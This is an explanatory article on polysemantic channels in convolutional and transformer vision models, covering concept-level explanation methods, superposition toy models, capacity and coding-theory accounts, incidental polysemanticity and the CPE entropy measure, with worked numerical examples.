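# Polysemantic neurons and channels in vision models, and how they obstruct concept-level explanation

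## What it means for a channel to carry several concepts

A polysemantic channel is a part of an image-recognition network that responds strongly to two or more unrelated things. One channel in a widely used network responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The term comes from linguistics, where a word with several meanings, such as "bank", is called polysemous. These channels make it harder to explain what a network does, because the usual way to explain a prediction is to describe briefly what each important channel detects and build the explanation from those descriptions.

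### Filters, channels and neurons

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A filter is a small block of weights, say five by five, that slides over the grid. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, and in most designs it then replaces a negative total with zero. The totals form a new grid called a channel, and each value in it is an activation. Activations are high where the local pattern fits the weights. When researchers write that a channel "fires" for fur, they mean its activations are high where the image shows fur.

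A layer has many filters, often hundreds, and each produces a channel. Each filter in the next layer slides over all of these channels together, with a separate block of weights for each channel, and so combines simple patterns into complicated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces this process through InceptionV1, a network trained to classify the photographs of ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. It reports that the weights connecting simple curve detectors to more selective ones in the next layer are positive along the arc of the curve and negative for curves that bend the opposite way. In later layers, the same sort of wiring produces channels that respond to whole dog heads.

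Strictly speaking, a neuron is a single value in the grid. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) writes it as layer[x, y, z], where x and y give the position and z the channel number, and writes the whole channel, across every position, as layer[:, :, z]. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in which part of the image they cover, so we can ask what the channel detects without repeating the question for each neuron. The literature uses these terms loosely. The "neurons" in *Zoom In* are mostly channels, and "unit" can mean either. Researchers also often reduce a channel to one number. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), for example, sums a channel over all its positions, which records how much it fired but loses the location.

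Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, have no sliding filters of this kind in their later layers. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and then lets the tokens exchange information. The closest equivalent to a channel is one unit read across all the tokens, which also gives one number per patch. The match is imperfect because, after several rounds of exchange, a token can hold information from anywhere in the image. *CFM* (2026), a paper on extracting nameable concepts from vision models, describes how this affects naming. Evaluators can use a convolutional channel's activations to mask an image, so that whoever names the channel sees only the region that activated it. A standard transformer's patch tokens locate things too poorly for that, so evaluators usually show the entire image. A neuron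 may then look mixed partly because of unrelated content elsewhere in the image.

### From a channel to an explanation

*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks concept-level explanation into three operations: finding what drives each channel, putting that into words, and using the words to explain a particular prediction. Most methods perform one or two of these operations.

The raw material for the first operation is a set of top patches. A program runs a large set of images through the network, ranks them by how strongly the channel responded, and keeps the best few, usually cropped or masked to the responsible region. "Strongly" can mean activation, but it can also mean relevance, which is how much the channel contributed to a given output. One simple way to compute relevance, and the one Hesse and colleagues use, multiplies each activation by the output's sensitivity to it and adds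 up over positions:

relevance of channel c for output y = Σₚ a_c(p) · ∂y/∂a_c(p)

Here a_c(p) is the activation of the channel at position p, and the second factor is the rate at which y changes with that activation. A channel can activate strongly on an image and still have almost no relevance if the later layers give it very little weight for the class in question.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, argue for choosing top patches by relevance because they found that the network does not always use a channel that is highly active. (Their measure differs from the formula above. It starts from the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it.) For one channel in the network VGG-16, they collected the twelve image segments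 in which the channel mattered most for the class "dog", and read the set as "fur". Relevance is always measured for a particular output, so the same channel can have a different set of top patches for every class that uses it. Comparing these sets can help show that a channel is polysemantic, but looking at only one can mislead, because the patches for "dog" could look uniform while those for another class show something else.

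The next step is naming, which for a long time people did by hand, looking at the patches and writing down what they had in common. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names they chose rest on their subjective reading of the examples. Yu and colleagues instead use a large vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text.

Achtibat and colleagues examined a model's prediction of "Northern Flicker", a woodpecker. An ordinary heat map of important pixels highlighted the bird's head but didn't show whether colour or shape had mattered, so they computed the relevance of individual channels for this image. Two channels they had named "dots" mapped onto the torso. "Red spot" and "black eyes" mapped onto the head, and "red spot" also mapped onto the tail feathers. Summing each channel's relevance gives its share in the decision, and the dotted texture had the largest share.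 The same calculation works between layers. For an image of a bee-eater, a VGG-16 channel they called "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Some methods join many such links into an explanation chain, which traces a prediction layer by layer.

The relevance scores in such an account are computed from the network's weights and activations, but whoever looked at the patches wrote the channel descriptions. If the "red spot" channel also fires for something unrelated to red spots, its relevance score is still correct, but its description may be wrong.

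### Cats and cars

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* defines a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly, and as polysemantic if several features can determine this. The definition needs the word "strongly" because nearly any unit responds a little to many things. The glossary of *Zoom In* adds that the features must be unrelated, and calls monosemantic neurons "pure".

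The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* described it in 2017 as responding to two types of animal face, cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. People make such lists by looking at pictures, and the lists vary from one inspection to another, though both descriptions of this unit include animals and cars.

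Olah and colleagues use feature visualisation to argue that the unit is not responding to something cats and cars share, such as a pair of round shapes that could be either eyes or headlights. This technique computes an image from scratch that activates a unit as strongly as possible. The computed images contain cat eyes with whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and a detector for two round things side by side should not need whiskers. This is good evidence but not proof, because cats and cars could share a property that nobody has thought of. AISafety.info includes a similar qualification, saying that the unit has no common feature "as far as anyone can tell".

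Whether a neuron carries several concepts depends partly on how unrelated two things must be to count as separate concepts. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* reports that each neuron in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, corresponds to multiple, often unrelated, concepts, and gives ships and cars as an example. Many people would group both under "vehicles" and say that the neuron carries a single concept.

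Hesse and colleagues try to take the judgement out of human hands. They pick out channels that are relevant to at least two classes and then ask which channels in the layer below are responsible in each case. For channel c and class t they average, over the images of the class, the relevance of every lower channel to c. This gives a vector, ARV(c, t). The channel counts as polysemantic for classes t₁ and t₂ if the two vectors point in sufficiently different directions:

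cos(ARV(c, t₁), ARV(c, t₂)) < γ

Hesse and colleagues set the threshold γ at 0.5 and count a channel as polysemantic if it scores lower. A channel that serves two breeds of dog through one shared concept should draw on much the same lower channels for both, and so score high. Channel 1660 in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, which responds to clocks and cauliflowers, scored 0.47. These concepts have nothing visible in common, yet the score is only just below γ, so the result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. A channel can also draw on different inputs for the same concept. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways and then joins them in one unit. Hesse and colleagues compare classes, so differences of pose within a class average out, but two classes that show one concept in very different forms could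 still score below γ and be mistaken for two concepts.

The network can still distinguish cats from cars, because the next layer receives every channel at once and other channels can indicate which of the two is in the image. A person who inspects unit 55 alone lacks that information. The mixing can sometimes harm the network too. The CLIP study used the neurons' multiple meanings to mass-produce adversarial examples, images built to make the model go wrong. The leading explanation for why training produces such units is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.

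### One concept, many appearances

A unit whose top patches look nothing alike may still represent a single concept, so it is not necessarily polysemantic. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called such units multifaceted. One example is the "grocery store" output unit of a network similar to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. This unit has to respond to rows of produce, a cashier at work and a shop front seen from the car park. The "movie theater" unit has to respond to both the seats inside and the lit façade at night. The varied images for an output unit belong to one concept because the training labels put them in the same class.

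To bring out the facets, they took about 1,300 training images of a class and recorded each image's 4,096 activations in a late layer. They reduced these to two dimensions, grouped the points into ten clusters, and generated one synthetic image per cluster. For bell peppers, the images showed a single red pepper on white, several red ones together, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. When they applied the method to hidden layers, they found no noticeable facets in the first two. From the third layer upwards, the differences between facets grew from small changes in pose and colour to quite different objects.

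Hidden units have no class label, so it is harder to tell whether one responds to several facets of a single concept or to several concepts. The image generated for one sixth-layer unit looked like a turtle merged with a scuba diver. The fifteen images that activated the unit most strongly included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best. They could not tell whether the unit was an amalgam or their clustering had failed to separate the animals, and two further techniques for tracing the inputs did not settle the question. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, nonetheless cites their 2016 paper among the works that noted vision neurons firing on unrelated concepts.

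*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in CLIP that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and the written word "spider". Another unit responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. A comic-book panel and a printed word look almost nothing alike, so by appearance alone the Spider-Man unit is more mixed than the cat-and-car unit. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, treats it as an extreme kind of multifaceted neuron that responds to one concept at a higher level of abstraction. Goh and colleagues classified polysemantic units separately. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% not yet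 interpretable.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) seems to count CLIP's multimodal neurons as an extreme form of polysemanticity. This view has some merit, since a spider and a man in a red suit are related only through a name and a comic book. A rough way to distinguish multimodal neurons from polysemantic ones is to ask whether a person could use the neuron's label to predict what else activates it. Someone who hears "Spider-Man" can guess that drawings of the character and his written name will too, but nobody would guess the front of a car from "cat face".

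### What feature visualisation shows

Top patches have a weakness even when the images are well chosen. They show what was present when the channel fired, and that can include things that merely tend to accompany the cause. Feature visualisation avoids this because everything recognisable in the image is there to raise the activation. It starts from random noise, calculates for each pixel which small change would increase the activation, makes those changes, and repeats. Left alone, the procedure ends in high-frequency patterns that excite the unit and mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images, and the target becomes

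x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x and R(x) is the penalty, for example on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

The procedure has one target and returns one image, which works for a channel that carries a single concept. For a polysemantic channel, Hesse and colleagues point out that the image may show one concept and leave out the rest, or show several together and be hard to read.

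The first outcome is expected of a method that only climbs from its starting point, since it stops at a nearby peak. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on multifaceted units by starting the climb from blends of two photographs from different clusters, such as a close-up of ostrich heads against the sky and ostriches on a distant plain. The result was usually one scene or the other and seldom a hybrid. Sometimes the starting image made no difference. For one hidden unit, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. Someone who saw only the yellow dog would have no evidence that anything else might activate the unit.

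An image optimized to activate a channel can blend several concepts because the usual objective adds up the channel's activation over the whole image, so different regions can develop towards different concepts. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the jumbled images that earlier methods produced for multifaceted units. The optimized image for channel 1660 is such a blend, with cauliflower texture and pieces of digital clock side by side.

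A partial remedy is to compute several images at once and reward them for differing from one another. *Feature Visualization* used such a diversity term to produce images of the cats, foxes and cars that unit 55 responds to. A diversity term can also correct a label that is too narrow. A single image for another unit suggested the top of a dog's head, but the varied set suggested fur texture in general, and the dataset images supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a fur-like surface. However, rewarding difference can introduce irrelevant details such as stray eyes, so variety in the computed images is a reason to check real photographs but does not prove that a unit carries several concepts.

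More pictures help only if they can be used in the next step, which is naming the channel. Most concept-level methods assume that every concept they read off a channel is monosemantic, meaning that the channel can be given a single meaning. Yu and colleagues call this a "naive assumption". It also matters for the connections between channels. Olah and colleagues note that when a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that cannot be examined individually.

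## Why training puts several concepts in one channel

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A classifier's loss depends on the classes it predicts, not on whether a person could describe each channel, so training can produce a channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers. According to the superposition hypothesis, channels mix concepts because the layer has too few channels to give each concept its own. Mixing can also occur when there are enough channels, either because the network represents concepts along directions that don't line up with individual channels or because chance assigned two concepts to one channel at the start of training.

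Theoretical work on this subject is mostly about features. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a person could name it. Concepts are the features that people can recognise.

### Three features in two channels

Suppose a layer has only two channels, and later layers need to know whether a cat, a clock or a car is present at a given position. A cat adds 1 to the first channel, a clock adds 1 to the second, and a car adds 1 to both. If we write the two activations as a pair (h₁, h₂), each feature has a direction:

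cat = (1, 0), clock = (0, 1), car = (1, 1)

The first channel fires for cats and cars and the second for clocks and cars, so both are polysemantic. The next layer can still recover all three features with weighted sums, each followed by ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

- cat: ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
- clock: ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
- car: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Present at the position | (h₁, h₂) | Cat readout | Clock readout | Car readout |
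|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| clock | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| clock and car | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| cat and clock | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| all three | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The readouts are exact when only one thing is present. When a car appears with a cat or with a clock, the car readout is 2, which is still right if any positive value counts as "yes". The scheme fails only when a cat and a clock occur together. Together they produce the same activations as a car alone, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases from these channels.

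The network's errors from this failure become negligible when features are rare. If each feature is present at 1% of positions, independently of the others, a cat and a clock coincide at one position in 10,000. But rarity doesn't help a person who reads only the first channel. If its value is 1, they know that there is either a cat or a car, and the two are equally likely however rare both are. The top patches could mislead them further, because the first channel reaches its highest value when a cat and a car coincide. A few photographs of cats sitting on cars might suggest a concept that the layer doesn't use.

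*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, works through an even smaller case, in which two on-off features share one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, and are read out with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These readouts fail only when both features are present, so the errors become negligible as the features become rarer. Without a ReLU, the best readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A layer that scores poorly on a purely linear test for a concept may therefore still contain the concept in a form that the next layer can use.

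### The toy model of superposition

The cat, clock and car directions were chosen by hand, which leaves open whether training would arrive at anything similar. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with very small networks. Each network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to reconstruct the original:

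h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction Wᵢ that stores feature i. The transposed matrix Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, and b holds one adjustable constant, called a bias, for each output. The data is synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

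where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet model, for which telling dog breeds apart is a central task, so that a floppy-ear detector might be among its most important features.

"Toy Models of Superposition" trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

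The loss explains both results. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second measures interference: when feature i is present, the readout for feature j shifts by Wⱼ · Wᵢ, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. In the linear network, the cost of interference always cancels the gain from an extra feature. With the ReLU, if feature i is present at full strength and nothing else is, the error on feature j becomes

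ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This is zero whenever the overlap is negative, or positive but small enough for a negative bias to cancel it. Overlapping directions therefore cause little error on inputs that contain one feature and most of their error on inputs that contain several. Sparsity determines how common those inputs are. With five features at 90% sparsity, about 8% of inputs contain two or more.

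Larger layers have much more room for this. A space with m dimensions has only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. According to results reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the number of features active at once is a tighter limit than the total number of features. For a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as k², but only logarithmically with the total number of features, d. A method that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations can work with a width of about k log(d/k). A convolutional layer cannot run such a search in one step, because it only computes weighted sums and applies a simple function such as ReLU. Still, a patch of a photograph usually shows few objects, so a layer with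 hundreds of channels could plausibly hold many more features than channels.

### Which features have to share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the layer's dimensions as a limited resource and ask how training divides it among the features. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

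Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as its direction overlaps more with theirs. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the two-channel example, the cat and the clock each have a capacity of 1/2 and the car has 2/3, for a total of 5/3 out of a possible 2. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart would have 2/3 each and reach the full 2, but that arrangement requires negative activations, which a channel can't have after a ReLU.

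Under their allocation rule, a fixed total capacity goes wherever a little more of it would reduce the loss most. Features that share dimensions must benefit equally from slightly more capacity, since otherwise moving some from one feature to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a dimension to itself if its marginal benefit still exceeds this common level when it has the full dimension, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even when it has none.

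To derive exact thresholds, Scherlis and colleagues used a toy network that has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer squaring units than features. The result depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is the average of x⁴ once they have been scaled to a variance of 1. Kurtosis is high for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. If k is above 3 and λ is the common rate, then

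- vᵢ > λ: the feature gets its own dimension
- 2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ: the feature shares
- vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1): the network ignores it

Features share a channel only if their kurtosis, k, is above 3. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are then spread evenly around zero, k is 9/(5p), so a feature present more than 60% of the time never shares. A feature present 10% of the time has a kurtosis of 18 and will share if its importance is between about 12% and 100% of λ. For a feature present 1% of the time, the lower limit drops to about 1% of λ. In an image classifier, this would mean that rare features of middling importance end up in mixed channels, while the most important features have their own channels.

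The second half of that prediction is less secure, because it depends on the toy model. When Scherlis and colleagues ran Elhage and colleagues' model with six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the rest sometimes shared a dimension with others. The two models also differ in how many features each unit mixes. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, the features often form small groups that interfere only within the group, so with suitably chosen axes each unit would mix only a few. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, all the sharing features form one large group, and each unit mixes many. We can't infer from either result how many concepts to expect in a channel of a real vision network.

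Another approach, taken by Marshall and Kirchner (2024) in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, uses coding theory, the study of how to represent messages so that a receiver can recover them from a limited or noisy signal. In the two-channel example, each channel is either on or off, so the pair can represent only four messages, and "nothing", "cat", "clock" and "car" use all four patterns. A cat together with a clock must therefore share a pattern with one of these.

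Codes can also mix messages to protect them from loss, even when there is enough room to send each one separately. For example, two bits can be sent with a third that is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1. If any one of the three is lost, the other two determine it. Much like a polysemantic channel, the third bit depends on both messages and reveals neither by itself. If training favoured this kind of protection against noise, mixed channels could appear even in a layer with plenty of capacity. This argument rests on an analogy, and only measurements on trained networks could confirm it.

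### Features that do not line up with the channels

Suppose a layer with two channels stores only cats and cars, in the directions cat = (1, 1) and car = (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the two concepts don't interfere. If h₁ and h₂ are the channel activations, (h₁ + h₂)/2 gives the cat value and (h₁ − h₂)/2 gives the car value, even when both appear together. The layer has enough channels for both concepts, but the first channel still fires for both because their directions lie at 45 degrees to the channel axes.

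This case shows how polysemanticity differs from superposition. Polysemanticity is observed in what a channel responds to, while superposition is a claim about how a layer stores its features. Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every feature to a set accuracy. Rotating the axes changes which channels look mixed but not the angles between the features, so the channels in the rotated cat-and-car example are polysemantic even though the features are not in superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that neuron labels cannot establish how many features a layer holds or how they are arranged. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction, calling superposition a possible cause of *some* of the polysemantic neurons found in practice.

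The right rotation could give each feature in the 45-degree layer its own axis, but no rotation can do that for the cat, clock and car, because there are three features and only two axes.

One reason to expect features to line up with channels in a convolutional network is that the activation function acts on each channel separately. Elhage and colleagues, who make this point, say the channels form a privileged basis. In the rotated example, a ReLU turns the car's (1, −1) into (1, 0). The next layer can still use h₂ to detect the cat and h₁ − h₂ to detect the car when only one is present. When both are present, the activations are (2, 0), so h₂ is zero and the next layer misses the cat. Giving each feature its own channel would avoid this error.

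However, the error occurs only when a cat and a car appear together. If that is rare, aligning the features with the channels barely lowers the loss, and random variation in training could outweigh such a small benefit. Sparsity therefore keeps the error from superposition low, but it also weakens the tendency of training to align features with channels.

A calculation can also require mixed units. One way to multiply two quantities x and y is to use the identity

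xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and assign one unit to x + y and another to x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find that both units respond to both quantities, although there are as many units as quantities. Whether such a unit is polysemantic depends on whether the sum counts as a concept in its own right. This may account for some puzzling units, but it is hard to think of a calculation that needs the sum of clocks and cauliflowers.

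All these examples rely on the assumption that each feature corresponds to one direction, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questions. Part of its evidence is that scaling the activations of a single layer in InceptionV1, which changes their size but not their direction, changes meaning later in the network. If direction alone determined which features were present, scaling should only make them stronger or weaker. This result suggests that the linear picture is incomplete, but it does not explain why any particular channel mixes the concepts it does.

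### Mixing by accident

A network starts training with random weights, so by chance each feature is slightly more strongly connected to some neurons than to others. If training strengthens each feature's strongest initial connection, two unrelated features may end up on the same neuron while other neurons go unused. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, demonstrates this in a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features.

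The main change is a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which pushes every weight towards zero with the same force λ. (This λ is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the rate in the capacity model.) Another part of the loss pushes the weights up so that the network reconstructs the features. For the weight Wᵢₖ between feature i and neuron k, the two forces combine to give a growth rate of

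(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) |Wᵢₖ| − λ

Because the upward push on a weight is proportional to its size while the downward push is constant, weights above a certain threshold grow and those below it shrink. This threshold rises during training until the feature depends on a single neuron.

With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs. In half of the collisions the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere, and one or both weights quickly drop to zero. In the other half, the signs are opposite, and the ReLU at the output removes the interference. Nothing then separates the two features, and the neuron stays mixed. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore roughly

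n² / 4m

The report tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons followed the formula, which predicts about 64 in the narrowest layer and 4 in the widest. One neuron per feature, or 256 neurons, would be enough to remove superposition in a comparable model, but making accidental collisions unlikely requires a number of neurons close to the square of the number of features, about 65,000.

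This toy model differs from a vision network in that its hidden layer has no ReLU, so a shared neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The channel that responds to clocks and cauliflowers, by contrast, has high positive activations for both. The report mentions another mechanism that could produce this. Two features that never occur in the same context can share a neuron harmlessly, because the context shows which one is present. This is closer to how a real channel behaves, but the experiments with 256 features did not test it.

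Another limitation is that each training input contained exactly one feature. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. One of the report's writers agreed that the result depends on the one-feature assumption but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together. The report also acknowledges that penalties of this type are not common in practice.

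Noise may have the same effect as the penalty. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, name neural noise alongside regularisation as a cause of incidental polysemanticity. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that training networks to handle random noise implicitly adds three terms to the loss, and that these terms lead to specialised neurons that fire sparsely. Collisions become possible when each feature is concentrated on few neurons, so noise could plausibly produce mixed channels in networks trained without an explicit penalty.

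If a mixed channel arose by accident, it might be repairable. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights so that later layers receive the same total, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and resuming training. The copies might then diverge until each represented one feature. The paper does not test this idea.

### From toy models to trained vision networks

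Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The main obstacle is that nobody has a list of the features in an image classifier. In a toy model, the researchers specify the features themselves, so they can check exactly which direction stores each one. In a real network, researchers can estimate directions from the activations, for instance with sparse autoencoders, but these methods already assume that the layer's activity is a sum of feature directions, so their output is weak evidence for that assumption.

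The synthetic features are also simpler than real ones. In the basic experiments they occur independently, whereas whiskers and cat ears usually appear together. Shi and colleagues report that correlation changes how features are arranged: features that seldom co-occur can point in opposite directions with little interference, while those that often co-occur may need separate directions or may even help to reconstruct each other. The basic toy model also only has to store features and return them, whereas a classifier must compute new ones at every layer. Elhage and colleagues did train networks to compute absolute values in superposition, but that task is much simpler than recognising a woodpecker.

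Researchers could still check the theories' predictions on vision models. Under superposition, concepts that share a channel should rarely appear together. Clocks and cauliflowers fit this prediction well, since few photographs contain both, but they also fit the accidental account, in which sharing persists because it does no harm. Examples of this kind therefore cannot decide between the two accounts.

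Widening a layer may not reveal whether its mixing comes from superposition or accident. If the number of useful features were fixed, superposition should disappear once there was a channel for each, while accidental mixing would decline only gradually. But in Elhage and colleagues' experiments with 400 features and 30 dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored. Photographs contain an enormous number of potentially useful features, so a wider vision layer might stay just as mixed under superposition. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether anyone could distinguish necessary from accidental mixing by examining the finished network alone, and which accounts for most of the mixing in real networks.

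Superposition is still a hypothesis about trained networks. *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, the abstract of a talk at a physics meeting, describes it as a hypothesis for both vision and language models, then studies toy models.

Shi and colleagues cite Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026) among the works that connect superposition with a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. The two-channel layer shows how the connection could work. Suppose an image shows no cat, clock or car, and an attacker adds a trace of cat and a trace of clock, each at a strength of 0.75. The activations are then (0.75, 0.75). The cat and clock readouts are zero and the car readout is 0.5, so the network detects a car although the attacker added nothing that resembles one.

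The attacks in the CLIP study also exploited neurons that respond to several concepts. These attacks are weak evidence about why training produced such neurons, because an attacker can exploit the overlap whether it came from a shortage of channels or an accident of initialisation.

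## How many concepts the channels of trained networks carry

Published counts of the concepts in a channel range from two or three to about eighteen. Yu and colleagues count the different words needed to describe a channel's top-activating patches. In ResNet-152, the average is 12.7 words in the last stage and 18.3 in the stage before it. Manan Gupta and Dhruv Kumar sort the top patches into groups of similar pictures and mostly get two or three. Goh and colleagues, judging by eye, call only 18% of their CLIP units polysemantic.

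Much of this disagreement comes from the measures rather than the networks. The measures count different things (words, groups of pictures or human verdicts), and neither of the automatic ones checks whether two concepts are unrelated, as the definition of a polysemantic channel requires.

Most of the measurements come from ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. A ResNet has four stages of layers, which detect features ranging from simple patterns in stage 1 to whole objects in stage 4. The number in its name is the number of layers.

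### Counting words

Yu and colleagues built their score, Concept Polysemanticity Entropy (CPE), as part of a system that explains predictions in words. They computed it for 3,840 channels at the stage outputs of ResNet-152. For each channel, they picked the 15 most relevant patches and showed all 15 together to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, asking it to describe each patch in three words, which are the concept atoms.

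The instructions to GPT-4o strongly affect its output. The model first looks for anything that at least five of the 15 patches share. It may use 13 kinds of description, including object category, scene, colour, texture, material, position, brightness and shape. It then describes each patch with the shared items that appear in it and fills any remaining places with words specific to that patch. A patch showing a terrier on a lawn might receive "dog", "white" and "grass". These count as three atoms, although a person would probably see one concept with its usual colour and surroundings.

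A smaller language model, DeBERTa, then compares the atoms in pairs and merges those that mean the same thing, such as "fence" and "barrier". Merging removes 3.5 atoms per channel on average, and 4.4 in stage 3.

The 15 patches have 45 words between them. If atom i accounts for nᵢ of these and P different atoms remain after merging, the score is

pᵢ = nᵢ / (45 + Pad)

CPE = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log(P + Pad)

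The numerator is the entropy of the atoms, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. It is zero if one atom accounts for everything and highest if all atoms are equally common. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of atoms makes the maximum 1.

Pad corrects a flaw in an earlier version of the score. Suppose all 15 patches receive the same three words. The three atoms are then equally common, so the entropy is at its maximum for three atoms and the earlier score is 1, the worst possible, even though the channel is as uniform as it can be. When a channel has fewer than 15 atoms, Yu and colleagues therefore add dummy atoms, each with a count of one, to bring the total to 15. A channel with three real atoms gets 12 dummies.

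With this correction, channels in ResNet-152 scored between about 0.5 and 1. The average was highest in stage 3 and lower in the first and last stages. Yu and colleagues take this to suggest that networks represent elementary features and abstract objects more cleanly than intermediate concepts.

Padding accounts for part of that pattern. Before Yu and colleagues introduced it, the channels with a misleading score of 1 were mostly in stages 1 and 4, and padding lowered their scores. It adds dummies to the average channel in stage 4, which has 12.7 atoms, but not to the average channel in stage 3, which has 18.3. But padding doesn't affect the atom counts, which are also lowest in stage 4, so GPT-4o did use fewer different words there.

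### What raises the score

Yu and colleagues interpret a high CPE as a sign that a channel combines many meanings. The few invented channels below show what else can raise it. Their scores come from putting made-up word counts into the formula, not from Yu and colleagues' paper.

In one channel, all 15 patches might receive the same three words. Another channel might mix two concepts, with 8 patches sharing one set of three words and 7 sharing a different set. If the describer used more varied words, every patch might still get one shared word, such as "dog", but the other two words would be unique to that patch, such as "brown" and "sofa" for one and "wet" and "beach" for the next.

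| | All three words shared | One word shared, two unique to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One concept in all 15 patches | 0.70 (3 atoms) | 0.85 (31 atoms) |
| Two concepts, in 8 and 7 patches | 0.85 (6 atoms) | 0.90 (32 atoms) |

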